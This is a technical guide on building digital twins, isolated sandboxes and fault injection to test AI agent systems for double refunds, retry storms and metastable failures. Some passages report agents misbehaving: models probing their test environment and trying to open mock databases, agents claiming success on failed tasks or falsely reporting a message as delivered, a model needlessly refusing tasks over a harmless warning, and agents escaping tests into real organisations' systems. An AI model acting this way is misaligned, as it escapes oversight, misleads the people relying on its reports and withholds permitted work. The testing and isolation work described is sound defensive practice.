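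Real software under real load produces effects such as retry storms. The hotel-booking application in SREGym could produce one because its services competed for processor time. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a test of the servers that run language models, in which a load generator sends five queries a second with up to 300 simulated users. The test then delays all traffic to one server by a second, or puts its graphics processor under stress. It injects one fault at a time to keep causes and effects clear, though the paper acknowledges that a slowed processor and a slow network may coincide in operation. A tester could inject both faults together in the same setup.

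The drawbacks are that a realistic load needs many machines, which is expensive, and that the retailer can run only software it owns, licenses or can download.

### Stubs that replay recorded measurements

A third kind of twin replaces each service's software with a stub that replays the real service's recent telemetry (its response times, error rates, and processor and memory use). The twin connects the stubs using a map of which service calls which.

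Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, use such a twin to check repairs before making them. Their system, GuardedAct, works on a live incident in this order:

1. A language model reads a diagnosis of the fault and proposes repairs from five permitted types, such as restarting a service or undoing a configuration change.
2. The stubs replay the latest five minutes of telemetry, and the simulator applies one proposed repair to the stub of the service concerned.
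3. The simulator passes the effects along the dependency map for 60 simulated seconds and records changes in delay, errors and traffic at each service downstream.
4. GuardedAct either carries out the repair or refers it to a person, depending on the simulated damage and on how easily the repair can be undone.

The blast radius B measures damage across all services within three steps of the repaired one. For each service, multiply its traffic weight (its share of traffic) by the fraction of the simulated minute for which it is degraded; B is the sum of these products. A service is degraded if its slowest 1% of requests take over 50% longer than before, or if its error rate has risen by more than five percentage points. For example, if a restart degrades a service with a weight of 1.0 for six seconds and another with a weight of 0.5 for twelve seconds, then B = 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

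The decision depends on a second score, the rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed in the incident, and r is a fixed score for how reversible each type of repair is. By default, GuardedAct proceeds automatically if RC is at least 0.6. A restart has r = 0.1, so if B_max is 0.5, the restart above scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person. Undoing a configuration change has r = 0.9, so its score can never fall below 0.9. At the default threshold, GuardedAct will therefore always carry out this repair, however much damage the twin predicts.

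Cai and colleagues tested the system on a social-network application with 30 running components, using five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each. When the language model acted directly, its repairs degraded 25.6% of the healthy services. GuardedAct reduced this to 5.2% and raised the share of trials in which the application recovered from 64% to 87.4%. The simulation added about 8.2 seconds per repair.

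Not all of that improvement came from the twin. Restricting the model to the five types of repair, with no sandbox, reduced the damage to 14.2% and raised recovery to 78%. GuardedAct also referred 35% of repairs to a person, so the drop from 14.2% to 5.2% is a fair estimate of what simulation and referral achieved together.

This construction has a basic weakness for finding unknown coupled failures because effects can travel only along connections that somebody has mapped, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the map may be incomplete in a fast-changing system. For example, a shared login service missing from the map would not appear in the simulation. Five minutes of ordinary telemetry also contain no measurements of an overloaded queue. The short horizon is another limit. In the DynamoDB outage, AWS's server leases were renewed every few minutes, so most would have outlasted a 60-second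 simulation.

### A language model that imitates the tools

The easiest replica to set up is a second language model instructed to behave like the payment service. The tester writes a description, and the model generates plausible replies to anything the agent tries, so the tester doesn't have to write code for unusual requests.

Models predict a tool's replies more reliably than they predict the changes to its state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated environments. Each model received the tool's source code and the complete state before the call, and had to predict both the reply and every change to the state. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers. This task is easier than the one a tester would usually set, because a payment company, for example, does not share its source code.

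The models predicted the state correctly for 97–100% of calls that should change nothing, but for only 10–23% of calls that should change something. Accuracy fell from 36–72% for calls with one change to at most 4% for calls with five. Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy on state-changing calls only to 19–25%.

The scoring counts the whole state as wrong if one value is wrong. Some values, such as the exact time a program runs, are impossible to predict from its code. In one test, a call to verify a one-time password had to update five fields, and all seven models got the time of verification wrong or left it out. But such values occurred in only 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures.

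The models sometimes invented a reason to refuse a valid request. This would be particularly misleading in a fault-injection test, because the tester would see the agent struggling with a fault that nobody had injected. One model, asked to simulate a tool that stores wildlife observations, rejected three records as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected the same records for having invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid.

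The models also often gave the right reply but the wrong state. For four of the seven, when a call made three or more changes and the model got the state wrong, its reply still matched the real one exactly at least half the time. An imitation payment service might confirm a refund but fail to record it. When the agent later checks, it finds no refund and pays again.

Simulators will probably improve. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for the task that got 45.3% of all states right, against 42.3% for the best of the seven general models. *GlobeBench* (2026), a later benchmark, lists Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate environments in seven fields of work. But tracking states more accurately would not give the simulator a queue. Its response time depends on traffic at the company that runs the model. If that company also runs the agents' model, an outage would stop the agents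 and the simulated payment service together, a coupling that the real system doesn't have.

### How the constructions compare

The table summarises the trade-offs for a tester who is looking for coupled failures.

| | Clone of an outside service | Real software | Telemetry stubs | Language-model imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Considerable to build and check, little to run | Little to build if the retailer already runs it, much to run at full load | Little, given good telemetry and a dependency map | Almost nothing to build, one model call per tool call |
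| Repeatability | High, from a saved state | High for data, lower for timing | High with the same recording | Low, as replies vary |
| State | As complete as the builders make it | Complete | Measurements only, no accounts | Often wrong after a change |
| Load behaviour | None unless the builders add limits and queues | Genuine, within the size of the test machines | A rough estimate near recorded conditions | Unrelated to the real service |
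| Coupled failures it can express | Lost confirmations with repeated actions, stale data, and overload if the limits are there | Shared causes, chains and feedback loops | Chains along known connections | Misleading replies that affect the agent's later choices |

Only real software gives all three kinds of coupling without extra work. A clone with a queue, accounts and a clock comes close, and for outside services it is usually the only option. The other two are better as supporting parts of a test than as the place where the failure happens.

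### Assembling the retailer's twin

No single construction suits every part of the refund example.

The orders database is the simplest part to reproduce. The retailer already runs it, so the sandbox should contain the same database software with invented customers and orders. The agents' memory is also a real data store with invented notes.

For the policy service, the tester should again run the real program, this time in several copies, because the failure of interest occurs when some copies have loaded a new refund rule and others have not. Each copy therefore needs its own cache and update schedule.

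The payment service belongs to another company, so the twin needs a clone of it. The clone has to keep accounts, handle 150 requests a second, queue the excess and offer the same status check as the original. It must also be able to pay a refund and then lose the confirmation. If the real service recognises a repeated request by its reference number and pays only once, the clone must do so too. Otherwise the test will produce double refunds that the real service would prevent.

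Recorded requests and replies can verify most of this but not the limit of 150, because recordings from normal days show the service handling only 100 requests a second. The retailer would have to get that limit from the provider's documentation or ask for a supervised load test.

The model service is harder, because it is both a dependency that may fail and the source of the agents' decisions. Replacing the model with a cheaper one would change how the agents react to errors, which is what is being tested. The agents should therefore use the same model as in operation, but reach it through a gateway inside the sandbox that can delay requests, limit their rate or return errors. The tester can then imitate an overloaded model service without overloading the real one, which other customers also use. To study how the model servers themselves slow down, the retailer needs to run a downloadable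 model on its own servers, as in *Beyond Microservices*.

Running thousands of complete agents would be expensive. A few hundred can make real decisions while a simple load generator supplies the rest of the 100 requests a second. The generator retries according to a fixed rule, which the tester should base on what the real agents do after a timeout.

A language model can safely simulate the customer, who writes messages and has no records to maintain. Telemetry stubs are good enough for services at the edge of the example, such as a warehouse system that affects refunds only by adding load to the orders database. The reviewing agent should be the real one because it is part of the system under test.

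After building the twin, the tester should check that it can fail the way the real services do. A short script can try to cause a double refund by sending a refund, discarding the confirmation and sending the refund again while one copy of the policy service has old rules. The twin's accounts should then show the same result the real services would have produced. If they don't, tests with agents will be weak evidence of how the real system behaves.

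### Isolating the sandbox

The more closely a digital twin matches the real system, the less reason an agent has to treat the two differently. Isolation therefore needs barriers that hold whatever the agent tries, and cannot depend on telling the agent that it is in a test.

Isolating the sandbox starts with its network, which should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. In the retailer's case, the only entry is the gateway to the hosted model. The hostnames of the payment, mail and policy services should resolve to their replicas, so that tools reach the replicas with their ordinary settings. Blocking by default also stops traffic that the tester forgot about, such as copies of messages that an error-reporting tool sends to another company.

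Fake credentials are the second barrier. Every password and key in the sandbox should work only there, so that the real payment service rejects any refund request that reaches it. The hosted model does need a real key, but the gateway can hold that key and add it to requests, so the agents never see it. Gruenbaum and colleagues also tie each credential to one simulated company, which prevents two tests on the same machines from reading each other's data.

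The replicas should still check the fake credentials as strictly as the real services check genuine ones, because disabling authentication can change how an agent behaves. The ClawsBench mocks did not do this, and displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". When GPT-5.4 ran in one agent program, it took the warning as a reason to stop and refused 39 runs across 21 tasks. In a different agent program, it saw the same warning and carried on.

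Li and colleagues found that all six of their models probed the test environment, for example by listing its settings or trying to open the mock services' databases directly. An agent that opened a database could read the answers or edit the accounts. None did in 7,224 runs, because the agent's user account had no permission to read the database files and the usual program for opening them was not installed. The agents that tried generally went back to the proper interface and finished their tasks.

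Every run also has to start from the same state. ClawsBench saves each database before a task and can restore it exactly, and RetryRealistic builds a new folder every time. A test of coupled failures must also reset caches, queues, the clocks, the agents' memory and any requests still in transit between services. A queue left over from one run could push the next into overload, and the tester would then blame the wrong fault for the failure.

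Finally, the agents should not have access to the records or to the switch that stops the test. An agent's report is weak evidence of what it did. In ClawsBench, two models received an error saying that a Slack channel did not exist, posted the message to Slack's help bot and reported that they had delivered it to the intended recipient. Li and colleagues scored runs by comparing the databases before and after, which exposes this kind of mistake. For the retailer, comparing accounts would reveal the second refund but not what led to it. To trace that, the tester also needs a second-by-second record of the length of each queue, the number of retries and the version of the rules in each policy copy.

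Several AI laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had gained access to real organisations' systems (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Anthropic attributed its cases to failures of the testing environment, according to Simmons's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (2026).

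A tester can catch many such mistakes by attacking the sandbox before running any agents in it. A script inside the sandbox should try to reach an outside address that the tester controls, both by domain name and by IP address, and through every tool the agents will have. It should also look for real keys in files, settings and the agents' memory. The tester should repeat these checks after every change to the sandbox, because one new tool with its own network connection is enough to break the isolation.

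## Injecting faults at chosen points and times

Once the twin works and is isolated, the tester can start injecting faults into it. A usable fault specification names a target, the type of fault, the condition that activates the fault, its duration and a random seed. An instruction such as "make the payment service unreliable" is too vague, because two engineers would carry it out differently and get results they could not compare.

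### What a fault specification contains

The target of a fault should be exact, for example the payment service's replies but not the requests it receives. The type is what happens to the target, such as a delay of a certain length or a particular error.

A fault can be set to activate at a time or on an event. *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jobs that train models on many processors, uses a schedule in which each entry gives a time, a worker process, a fault type and its parameters. Zhang and colleagues instead activated a fault at a given call number within a particular task. Counting calls usually suits agents better, because an agent may request a refund after five seconds in one run and twenty in the next.

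The condition that triggers a fault can also make it hard to separate the effect of the fault's type from the effect of its timing. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected four types of fault into 24 multi-step tasks. Timeouts and wrong values could affect any tool and typically occurred at the agent's second step. Missing tools and renamed parameters took effect only when the agent called a particular tool, typically at the fifth step. Any difference between the effects of these faults may therefore be partly due to when they occurred.

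A permanent fault lasts until somebody repairs it, a transient fault ends by itself, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. A fault's duration determines which responses can work. For example, a retry gets past a short transient fault, fails against a permanent one and sometimes succeeds against an intermittent one.

The seed fixes the injector's random choices, such as which 30% of confirmations an intermittent fault discards. If the injector drew its random numbers in the order calls arrived, one extra call would change every later draw. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) avoids this by deriving a separate seed for each possible fault from details such as the task, the trial and the step. A tester comparing two versions of an agent should leave the version's name out of the seed, so that both versions face the same faults.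 The same paper applies its fault probability to each step, which makes long tasks harder. At 20% per step, a task with one eligible step has a 20% chance of a fault, and a task with five has a 67% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8⁵).

In the refund example, suppose the retailer is changing a rule. Until now, a reviewer's approval has covered any refund on the same order for five minutes, but under the new rule it covers only one payment. The policy service runs in three copies, and each request goes to one of them at random. The test checks whether a lost confirmation and a late rule update can together cause a double refund.

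| | Fault 1: lost confirmation | Fault 2: late rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The payment service's replies to the agent loop | Copy 2 of the policy service |
| Type | Discard the reply after the accounts record the payment | Withhold the new rule |
| Activation | First refund on the coffee-machine order | The test publishes the new rule when fault 1 activates |
| Duration | One reply | 20 seconds |
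| Seed | 41, for the background traffic | 41, for the choice of copy that handles each request |

### Where to inject

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* describes a tool called llmmas-otel. A developer marks the possible injection points in the existing code and writes rules that select targets, such as one agent in one phase of the work. When a rule applies, the affected step keeps its usual place in the trace and gains labels that identify the rule and the fault.

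llmmas-otel can delay a model call or make it return a rate-limit error, a timeout, a network error or malformed output. This reproduces what one agent experiences during an outage, but not overload, because the error is raised inside that agent's program regardless of how many requests the other agents are sending. To reproduce overload, all the agents have to share the sandbox's gateway and its request limit.

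An injector at the tool call can return an error or a plausible wrong value. Kraishan, for example, changed returned numbers by 20 to 60% while leaving the tool's stored data correct. An injector that returns a timeout without running the tool imitates a lost request, so no money moves. To reproduce fault 1 in the table, the injector has to let the payment go through before returning the timeout. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so the specification has to include which one the injector should cause.

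llmmas-otel can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents. Shortening a message can do more harm than dropping it, because what arrives can still look complete. For example, the reviewer may write "Approved, provided the customer returns the machine" and only the first word may arrive. Injecting faults at this point cannot show which network problem would have caused the damage. *When Messages Go Wrong* traced network disturbances up to the agents in 3,780 runs and found that different disturbances could look the same to the receiving agent, and that one disturbance could have several effects or none that the agent could notice.

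An injector in the network or operating system can drop packets, freeze a process or make disk reads fail. These faults affect every program that relies on the damaged part, including ones the tester has forgotten, and they trigger the ordinary software's timeouts and retries. This makes it the best level for finding couplings nobody has mapped. It is a poor level for imitating a plausible wrong answer, because network software detects most damaged data and resends it, so the agent encounters a delay or a broken connection. When the retailer connects to another company's machines, it can also disturb only its own end of the connection.

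### Injecting below the interfaces under comparison

The choice of injection point can bias a comparison. Suppose the retailer wants to compare a basic refund tool with a safer one that checks a payment's status before repeating it. If the injector makes both tools report failure in 20% of calls, the agent receives errors that the safer tool would normally have recovered from itself.

*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compared interfaces that agents can use to configure computer networks. With the most basic interface, the agent typed commands directly into the network's machines. With the most structured one, it submitted a request that other software carried out as a transaction, with checks and the ability to undo a partial change. The same frozen machine might therefore lead to a half-finished change under one interface and a clean reversal under another. Half-finished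 and repeated changes were among the results the researchers wanted to measure, so they never injected these directly. Instead, they injected lost packets, cut links, frozen machines and locked data into the network underneath all the interfaces.

In the pilot by Bracciale and colleagues, agents using the structured interface completed 4 of 4 runs with faults, while agents typing commands completed none of 4 with the same faults. The faults did not affect the channel that carried the agents' changes, but the agents typing commands also had to examine the damaged network to decide what to do next. Bracciale and colleagues acknowledge this confound. The sample is also too small to show that the faults did any harm. Agents typing commands had completed the same task in only 4 of 20 runs without faults, and at that rate four failures in a row would happen 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

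### Symptoms and defects

A tester can slow the payment service by delaying its network traffic. This slowdown lasts until the injector stops, and repairing the service can't end it sooner. The tester can instead give the service a wrong setting, such as a limit of 10 connections when it needs 200, which slows the service until somebody corrects the setting.

Clark and colleagues call the first a symptom and the second a defect. SREGym, their benchmark for repair agents, injects defects so that the agents have something to repair. Clark and colleagues criticise two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, for running their injectors as programs that an agent could find and switch off. SREGym hides its injectors from agents. In ITBench, a loop that kept restarting programs could also "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

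Tests of coupled failures need both symptoms and defects. A symptom that the tester can end on command shows whether the system recovers by itself. If the service stays slow after an injected delay ends, something else is sustaining the failure. A defect is better for testing a weakness that has no effect until something triggers it. SREGym's retry storm combines the two, with short timeouts and 30 retries as the lasting defect and a burst of processor load as the temporary trigger. The tester should remove them separately, because if the load ends just as somebody corrects the timeouts, nobody can tell which change restored the service.

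### One experiment, step by step

For the double refund, an experiment would go as follows:

1. Define normal service in measurable terms. For example, 99% of legitimate refunds finish within a minute, and no customer receives more than they are owed.
2. Run a baseline with the injector in place but doing nothing, as *When Messages Go Wrong* does. If the baseline fails, the problem is in the twin, the injector or the agents, and the tester should fix it first.
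3. Restore the saved starting state, start the same traffic and inject the faults.
4. Confirm that the faults took effect, using the accounts and the rule version in each policy copy.
5. Remove the faults, by stopping a symptom or repairing a defect, and record the time.
6. Keep the traffic running and observe the recovery. Clark and colleagues keep checking the system after a repair, because an apparent recovery can be followed by a relapse. Here the tester should watch for longer than the five-minute life of an approval.
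7. Compare the final accounts with the correct ones, then check how the system got there.

The last step relies on the accounts because agents often report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. Agents designed to announce when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs.

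*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so checking the final accounts is not enough either. If an agent pays $360 and then takes back $180, the final balance is right, but the retailer still overpaid at first and might have been unable to recover the money.

### Requested and realised faults

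An injector can run without error and still not expose the agent to the intended fault. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts and wrong values occurred in at least 97% of the trials meant to include them. Missing tools occurred in only 71% and renamed parameters in 74%, because in the other trials the agent never called the affected tool at the right stage. Kraishan excluded the trials without a fault. This is reasonable for studying how agents respond to a fault, but it makes the remaining trials a selected group, because it removes those in which the agent took another route.

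*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that control simulated robot arms, and distinguishes requested faults from realised ones. A requested fault is one that the test specification calls for. It counts as realised only when the recorded inputs, states or timings show that the change happened to the intended target. *EAST* then checks whether the control program actually met the dangerous situation. For example, a changed release time has no effect on a handover if the run ends before the robot attempts one.

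In one experiment, all 1,600 requested faults occurred, but only 1,230 runs (77%) encountered the intended danger. A safety violation followed in 699 of those runs, which is 57% of them and 44% of all injections. The experiment also repeated each run with an injection that had no effect, and none of these 1,600 controls produced a false report of a violation caused by the injection.

The refund test needs the same distinction between a fault occurring and the agent encountering it. Fault 2 occurs when policy copy 2 lacks the new rule for 20 seconds. The agent encounters it only if its second refund request reaches copy 2 during that time, which happens in at most a third of runs. If 300 runs produce 100 such encounters and 10 double refunds, the double-refund rate is 3.3% per run and 10% per encounter. Adding more policy copies would change the per-run rate even if the agents behaved the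 same way.

Zhang and colleagues automatically checked that each injected fault had taken effect by comparing the faulty trace with a fault-free run of the same task. An oversized response, for example, had to be more than 1.3 times its normal size. If the expected sign of the fault was missing, they repaired the injector. When the fault was a call sent to the wrong tool, they also made sure that this tool behaved differently from the right one, because otherwise there would have been no fault.

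In a comparison of testing methods, 82 of EAST's 515 valid runs completed the task despite a safety violation. In one selected run, the injector changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong position but carried on and eventually passed the check for the original task, so a test that checked only the end of the run would have missed the mistake.

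### Matched runs

To tell whether a fault caused a difference between runs, the tester keeps everything else the same, including the starting state, the customer's message and the background traffic. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that does this for single agents. It runs the agent normally and stores every tool response, then reruns the agent using the stored responses with one changed. A third run can repeat the fault with a proposed fix in place.

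AgentCheck sends any agent call that is not in the store to the real tool. The first run also uses real tools, so Mazumder and Lia intend the method for sandboxed or read-only services. For refunds, the twin should supply the responses. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, so testing the double refund would also require extending it.

Whether a fix passes such a test may depend on how long the fault lasts. In one AgentCheck example, a tool that validates a schedule timed out, and the agent still claimed the schedule was valid. Adding an automatic retry solved the problem, but only because the injector had affected a single call. The retry would have failed too if the fault had been permanent.

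Giving the model the same seed in both runs makes them match more closely but doesn't guarantee a match. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) explains how the seed works. At each step, the software draws a random number for every possible token, divides each token's probability by its number and picks the token with the largest result. The seed makes those random numbers the same in both runs. But once one agent reads "Request timed out" and the other reads "Paid", the probabilities differ, so the same random numbers can select different tokens. From then on, the two texts can drift apart for reasons that have little to do with the fault.

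*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared several models and reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples when the models shared random numbers. Sharing them requires control over the sampling, which Kraishan did not have. Pairs of Kraishan's fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered that figure, to 39.9%.

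Ordinary variation may also explain a slowdown that llmmas-otel's developers measured in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. When they delayed one model call by one second, runs took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of about 14 seconds. They interpret this as a small delay spreading through many later steps, but a pause does not change the text that the model reads, and ChatDev's conversations can vary in length anyway. In a simple two-agent workflow, the same delay added 1.05 seconds on average. Comparing fault-free ChatDev runs with one another would show how much of the 48 seconds is ordinary variation.

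Matched pairs are informative when their two runs end differently. In a fault-free part of the ANI-Gamut pilot, the structured interface succeeded and typed commands failed on all six matched tasks. If the choice of interface made no difference, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded in any of these pairs, and the same one would succeed in all six only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Six pairs can therefore be enough to detect a very large effect, but detecting a smaller one takes many more.

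### Timing two faults

Some coupled failures depend on an order of events that simple injection cannot produce. *SequenceFI* (2026) gives the example of a shop whose payment service charges a customer, but the reply is lost. Making the checkout program fail, or making the payment service fail too early, prevents the charge. So the injector has to wait until the charge has taken effect and then drop the reply.

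*UndoBench* (2026) tested faults that occur between an action and its confirmation. In five workflows with no protection against repeats, a simple retry duplicated the action in all 400 trials. In a database update, a rule against duplicate entries blocked every repeat. If the fault had come just before the action, the retry would have been harmless. An agent that sees only a timeout cannot tell the two cases apart, so *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) evaluates each decision to retry against every hidden outcome that fits what the agent saw. The retailer should likewise test both a lost request and a lost confirmation.

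The time between two faults matters as much as their order. In the refund example, the payment goes through at second 0, the agent loop times out at second 10, and the model takes about two seconds to request the refund again. Suppose this second request goes to copy 2 of the policy service and has a new reference number, so the payment service treats it as a separate refund.

| When copy 2 receives the new rule | Rule it applies at second 12 | Result |
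|---|---|---|
| Before the first payment | New | Asks for another review |
| Second 8 | New | Asks for another review |
| Second 20 | Old | Accepts the earlier approval, and the customer receives $360 |

In all three tests, a confirmation is lost. In the second and third, the rule is also late, but only the third produces a double refund.

A fixed delay of 20 seconds will not always work, because the model's response time varies. If the model takes 11 seconds, the second request arrives at second 21, after the new rule has taken effect. To find out whether the failure is possible, the injector should withhold the rule until copy 2 has answered the second request. SequenceFI does something similar in a sign-up process, making a risk check fail only after the program has detected that the account creation succeeded.

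Testers can use fixed gaps between faults to find how close together the faults must be to cause a failure. FailBench, for example, crashes two workers at once in one test and three workers at 30-second intervals in another. A system that keeps one backup of each worker's data may recover between separate crashes but lose both copies if two workers crash at once. In the refund example, the tester could deliver the rule after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds, with many runs at each setting. If double refunds begin at a delay between 10 and 15 seconds, the retailer can compare that threshold with how long its real rule updates take to reach every copy.

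## Creating and measuring retry storms

A lost confirmation affects one refund, while a retry storm can delay every refund at once. Testers can use a short calculation to estimate when a storm can start. They should do this before running any agents, to find which loads and settings are worth testing.

### How retries multiply

Retrying is usually sensible. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* gives the example of a service that answers 99% of calls. If failures are independent, a client that can retry once gets an answer 99.99% of the time, because both attempts fail in only 0.01% of cases (0.01 × 0.01).

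The extra load is normally small. Let p be the probability that an attempt fails and k the largest number of attempts a client will make. The client always makes the first attempt. It makes a second only if the first fails, which has probability p, and a third only if the first two fail, which has probability p². The expected number of attempts is therefore:

1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1) = (1 − p^k)/(1 − p)

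With at most k = 3 attempts per request, the average is 1.01 attempts when 1% of attempts fail, 1.75 when half fail, and close to 3 when nearly all fail. Retries therefore add the most load when the service is least able to handle it. These averages also assume that attempts fail independently, which is not true in an overload because the second attempt joins the same queue that delayed the first.

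Retries at several layers multiply. Suppose the retailer's payment library, the refund tool that calls it, and the model that requests the tool each make up to three attempts. If every attempt fails, one refund produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 payment requests. If each layer instead makes three *retries* after its first attempt, the total is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from Google's book on running large services, gives this figure for a browser script, a frontend and a backend that all retry against one overloaded database. It advises engineers to decide which layer needs to retry, and to have an overloaded service return a specific status meaning that the layers above should not retry.

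### When an overload outlasts its trigger

In the refund example, 100 new refunds a second reach a payment service that can handle 150. Suppose agents wait ten seconds for a reply, retry immediately after a timeout and make at most three attempts in total. The payment service then stops for 30 seconds and returns at full speed.

During the first ten seconds of the stop, 1,000 requests join the queue. After that the earliest requests time out and the agents send them again, so 200 requests a second arrive. From the twentieth second, third attempts raise the rate to 300 a second. By the end of the stop the queue holds 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 requests.

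The payment service now handles 150 requests a second again, but a new request waits 40 seconds in the queue and its sender times out after 10. Every reply comes too late, so every refund still uses all three attempts. With 300 requests a second arriving and 150 leaving, the queue grows even though the payment service has recovered.

A five-second stop does no harm. It leaves 500 requests in the queue, but no request waits more than five seconds, and the spare capacity of 50 requests a second clears the backlog in ten seconds. A stop becomes dangerous when the queue reaches about 1,500 requests, which take ten seconds to process.

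The same reasoning gives the range of loads at which a storm can persist. Let λ be the number of new refunds a second. In normal conditions, the service can handle the load if λ is below 150. Once every attempt times out, the load is 3λ, and the overload sustains itself if 3λ is above 150, or λ is above 50. Between 50 and 150 new refunds a second, the system can run normally for months and still stay overloaded after a sufficiently long disturbance.

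| New refunds a second | Load if first attempts succeed | Load if every attempt times out | Prediction for a capacity of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 120 | Recovers after any disturbance |
| 60 | 60 | 180 | Normal, but can get stuck |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | Normal, but can get stuck |
| 160 | 160 | 480 | Overloaded without any disturbance |

An operator can end the storm by turning customers away, but has to cut new refunds from 100 a second to below 50, so returning to a rate that was safe yesterday is not enough. Lowering the limit from three attempts to two raises the bottom of the vulnerable range only to 75 refunds a second, which leaves the retailer still inside it. With 27 attempts, the range starts at 5.6 refunds a second.

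This calculation assumes that the queue has no limit, that the service handles requests in order of arrival, and that a request whose sender has stopped waiting takes as much work to process as any other. It also assumes constant capacity and a steady flow of new customers. Real systems can do better or worse. For example, overloaded servers often crash, which lowers capacity just as load rises. Google describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers stay healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

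### Two states at the same load

In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second. It received 9.5 a second from clients with a nine-second timeout and three retries. They raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds. The queue was still full ten minutes after arrivals returned to 9.5 a second. When they instead limited arrivals to 8 a second after the surge, the server recovered quickly.

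The simple calculation would not have predicted that recovery, because 8 new requests a second with four attempts each could produce 32 requests a second. The likely reason is the limit on the queue. The simulated server holds about 100 requests and rejects the rest immediately, so the longest wait is about ten seconds, only one second over the timeout. A small dip in the queue is then enough for requests to start succeeding again. Alvaro and colleagues found metastable behaviour at arrival rates between 9 and 10.5 a second, a much narrower range than the calculated 2.5 to 10. A tester should therefore treat the calculated range as a worst case and find the real one by experiment. The calculation is more accurate for queue size. Metastability set in at queue limits above about 90, which is the nine-second timeout multiplied by ten requests a second.

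The mathematical model describes the server by two numbers, the requests in its queue and the requests waiting to be retried. For each pair of numbers, the model gives the direction in which the system is most likely to move next. In a stable system, every direction leads back towards an empty queue, and in an unstable one, towards a full queue. A metastable system has both tendencies, so its queue stays nearly empty or nearly full for a long time and rarely moves from one to the other. A basic queue without retries can't behave like this, because it drains if arrivals are below capacity and fills if they are above.

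In the model, a metastable system eventually leaves the overloaded state by chance, but this can take a very long time. One two-server example, inspired by an industrial service, needed about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour. It received only 0.5 new requests a second, while its slower server could handle 2.8, so even ample spare capacity does not guarantee safety. No test can run for months, so if a system has not recovered after ten minutes, the tester should report that it did not recover within ten minutes, rather than that it never recovers.

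Alvaro and colleagues use the model to decide what to load-test, because setting up and running one test can take a day or more, while they can compute the model's map of likely directions in milliseconds. They first have to fit the model to short simulation runs, because its predictions are otherwise inaccurate.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats overload as a symptom and looks for the cause in how components affect one another. It defines a metastable fault as a cycle of components in which each one's attempt to recover from a disturbance can disturb the next. In a retry storm, the client tries to recover by resending its pending requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server tries to clear the queue by answering everything in order, so it spends capacity on retries of requests it has already answered. The paper proves,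 within its model, that a metastable failure always requires such a cycle. The cycle alone is not enough, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components act.

Nyx is a small programming language built to reproduce metastable failures. In one Nyx simulation, a server handles 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones, and the client resends every unanswered request after four steps, without limit. The system recovered from one surge, but after a more severe one its backlog grew without end. The failure was prevented either by making the client wait longer after each failed attempt or by having the server keep retries in a separate queue and answer original requests first. The separate queue works because the server can answer all 30 new requests in each step and use its remaining capacity to clear the backlog. It also avoids long pauses between attempts.

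A metastable failure may not look like an overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform, where a manager program had to keep a minimum number of servers active. After some servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their regular status messages. The manager treated them as crashed, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Servers went to sleep faster than replacements woke, so the remaining servers became even busier and missed their messages too. The number of active servers rose and fell indefinitely, even after the crashed ones had recovered. A test that records only queue lengths could miss this, so it should also record how many copies of each service are running.

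### What agents add

The clients in these models repeat the same request after a fixed time, whereas agents can do something different after each failure. *A Case for Simulation-Driven Resilience in Agentic Data Systems* (Charapko, Demirbas and Vig, 2026) argues that this variation defeats several common database protections.

An agent whose query times out may rewrite it, split it up or try one that needs more computation. The result looks like a new request to the database, so software that removes duplicates does not identify it as a retry. The same problem would undermine the separate queue for retries that worked in Nyx, because the server has to identify which requests are retries.

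Agents also split work into parallel subtasks, and one user's request can start dozens of database operations within milliseconds. At Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many database branches as people did and undid changes 50 times as often, according to figures that Charapko and colleagues cite.

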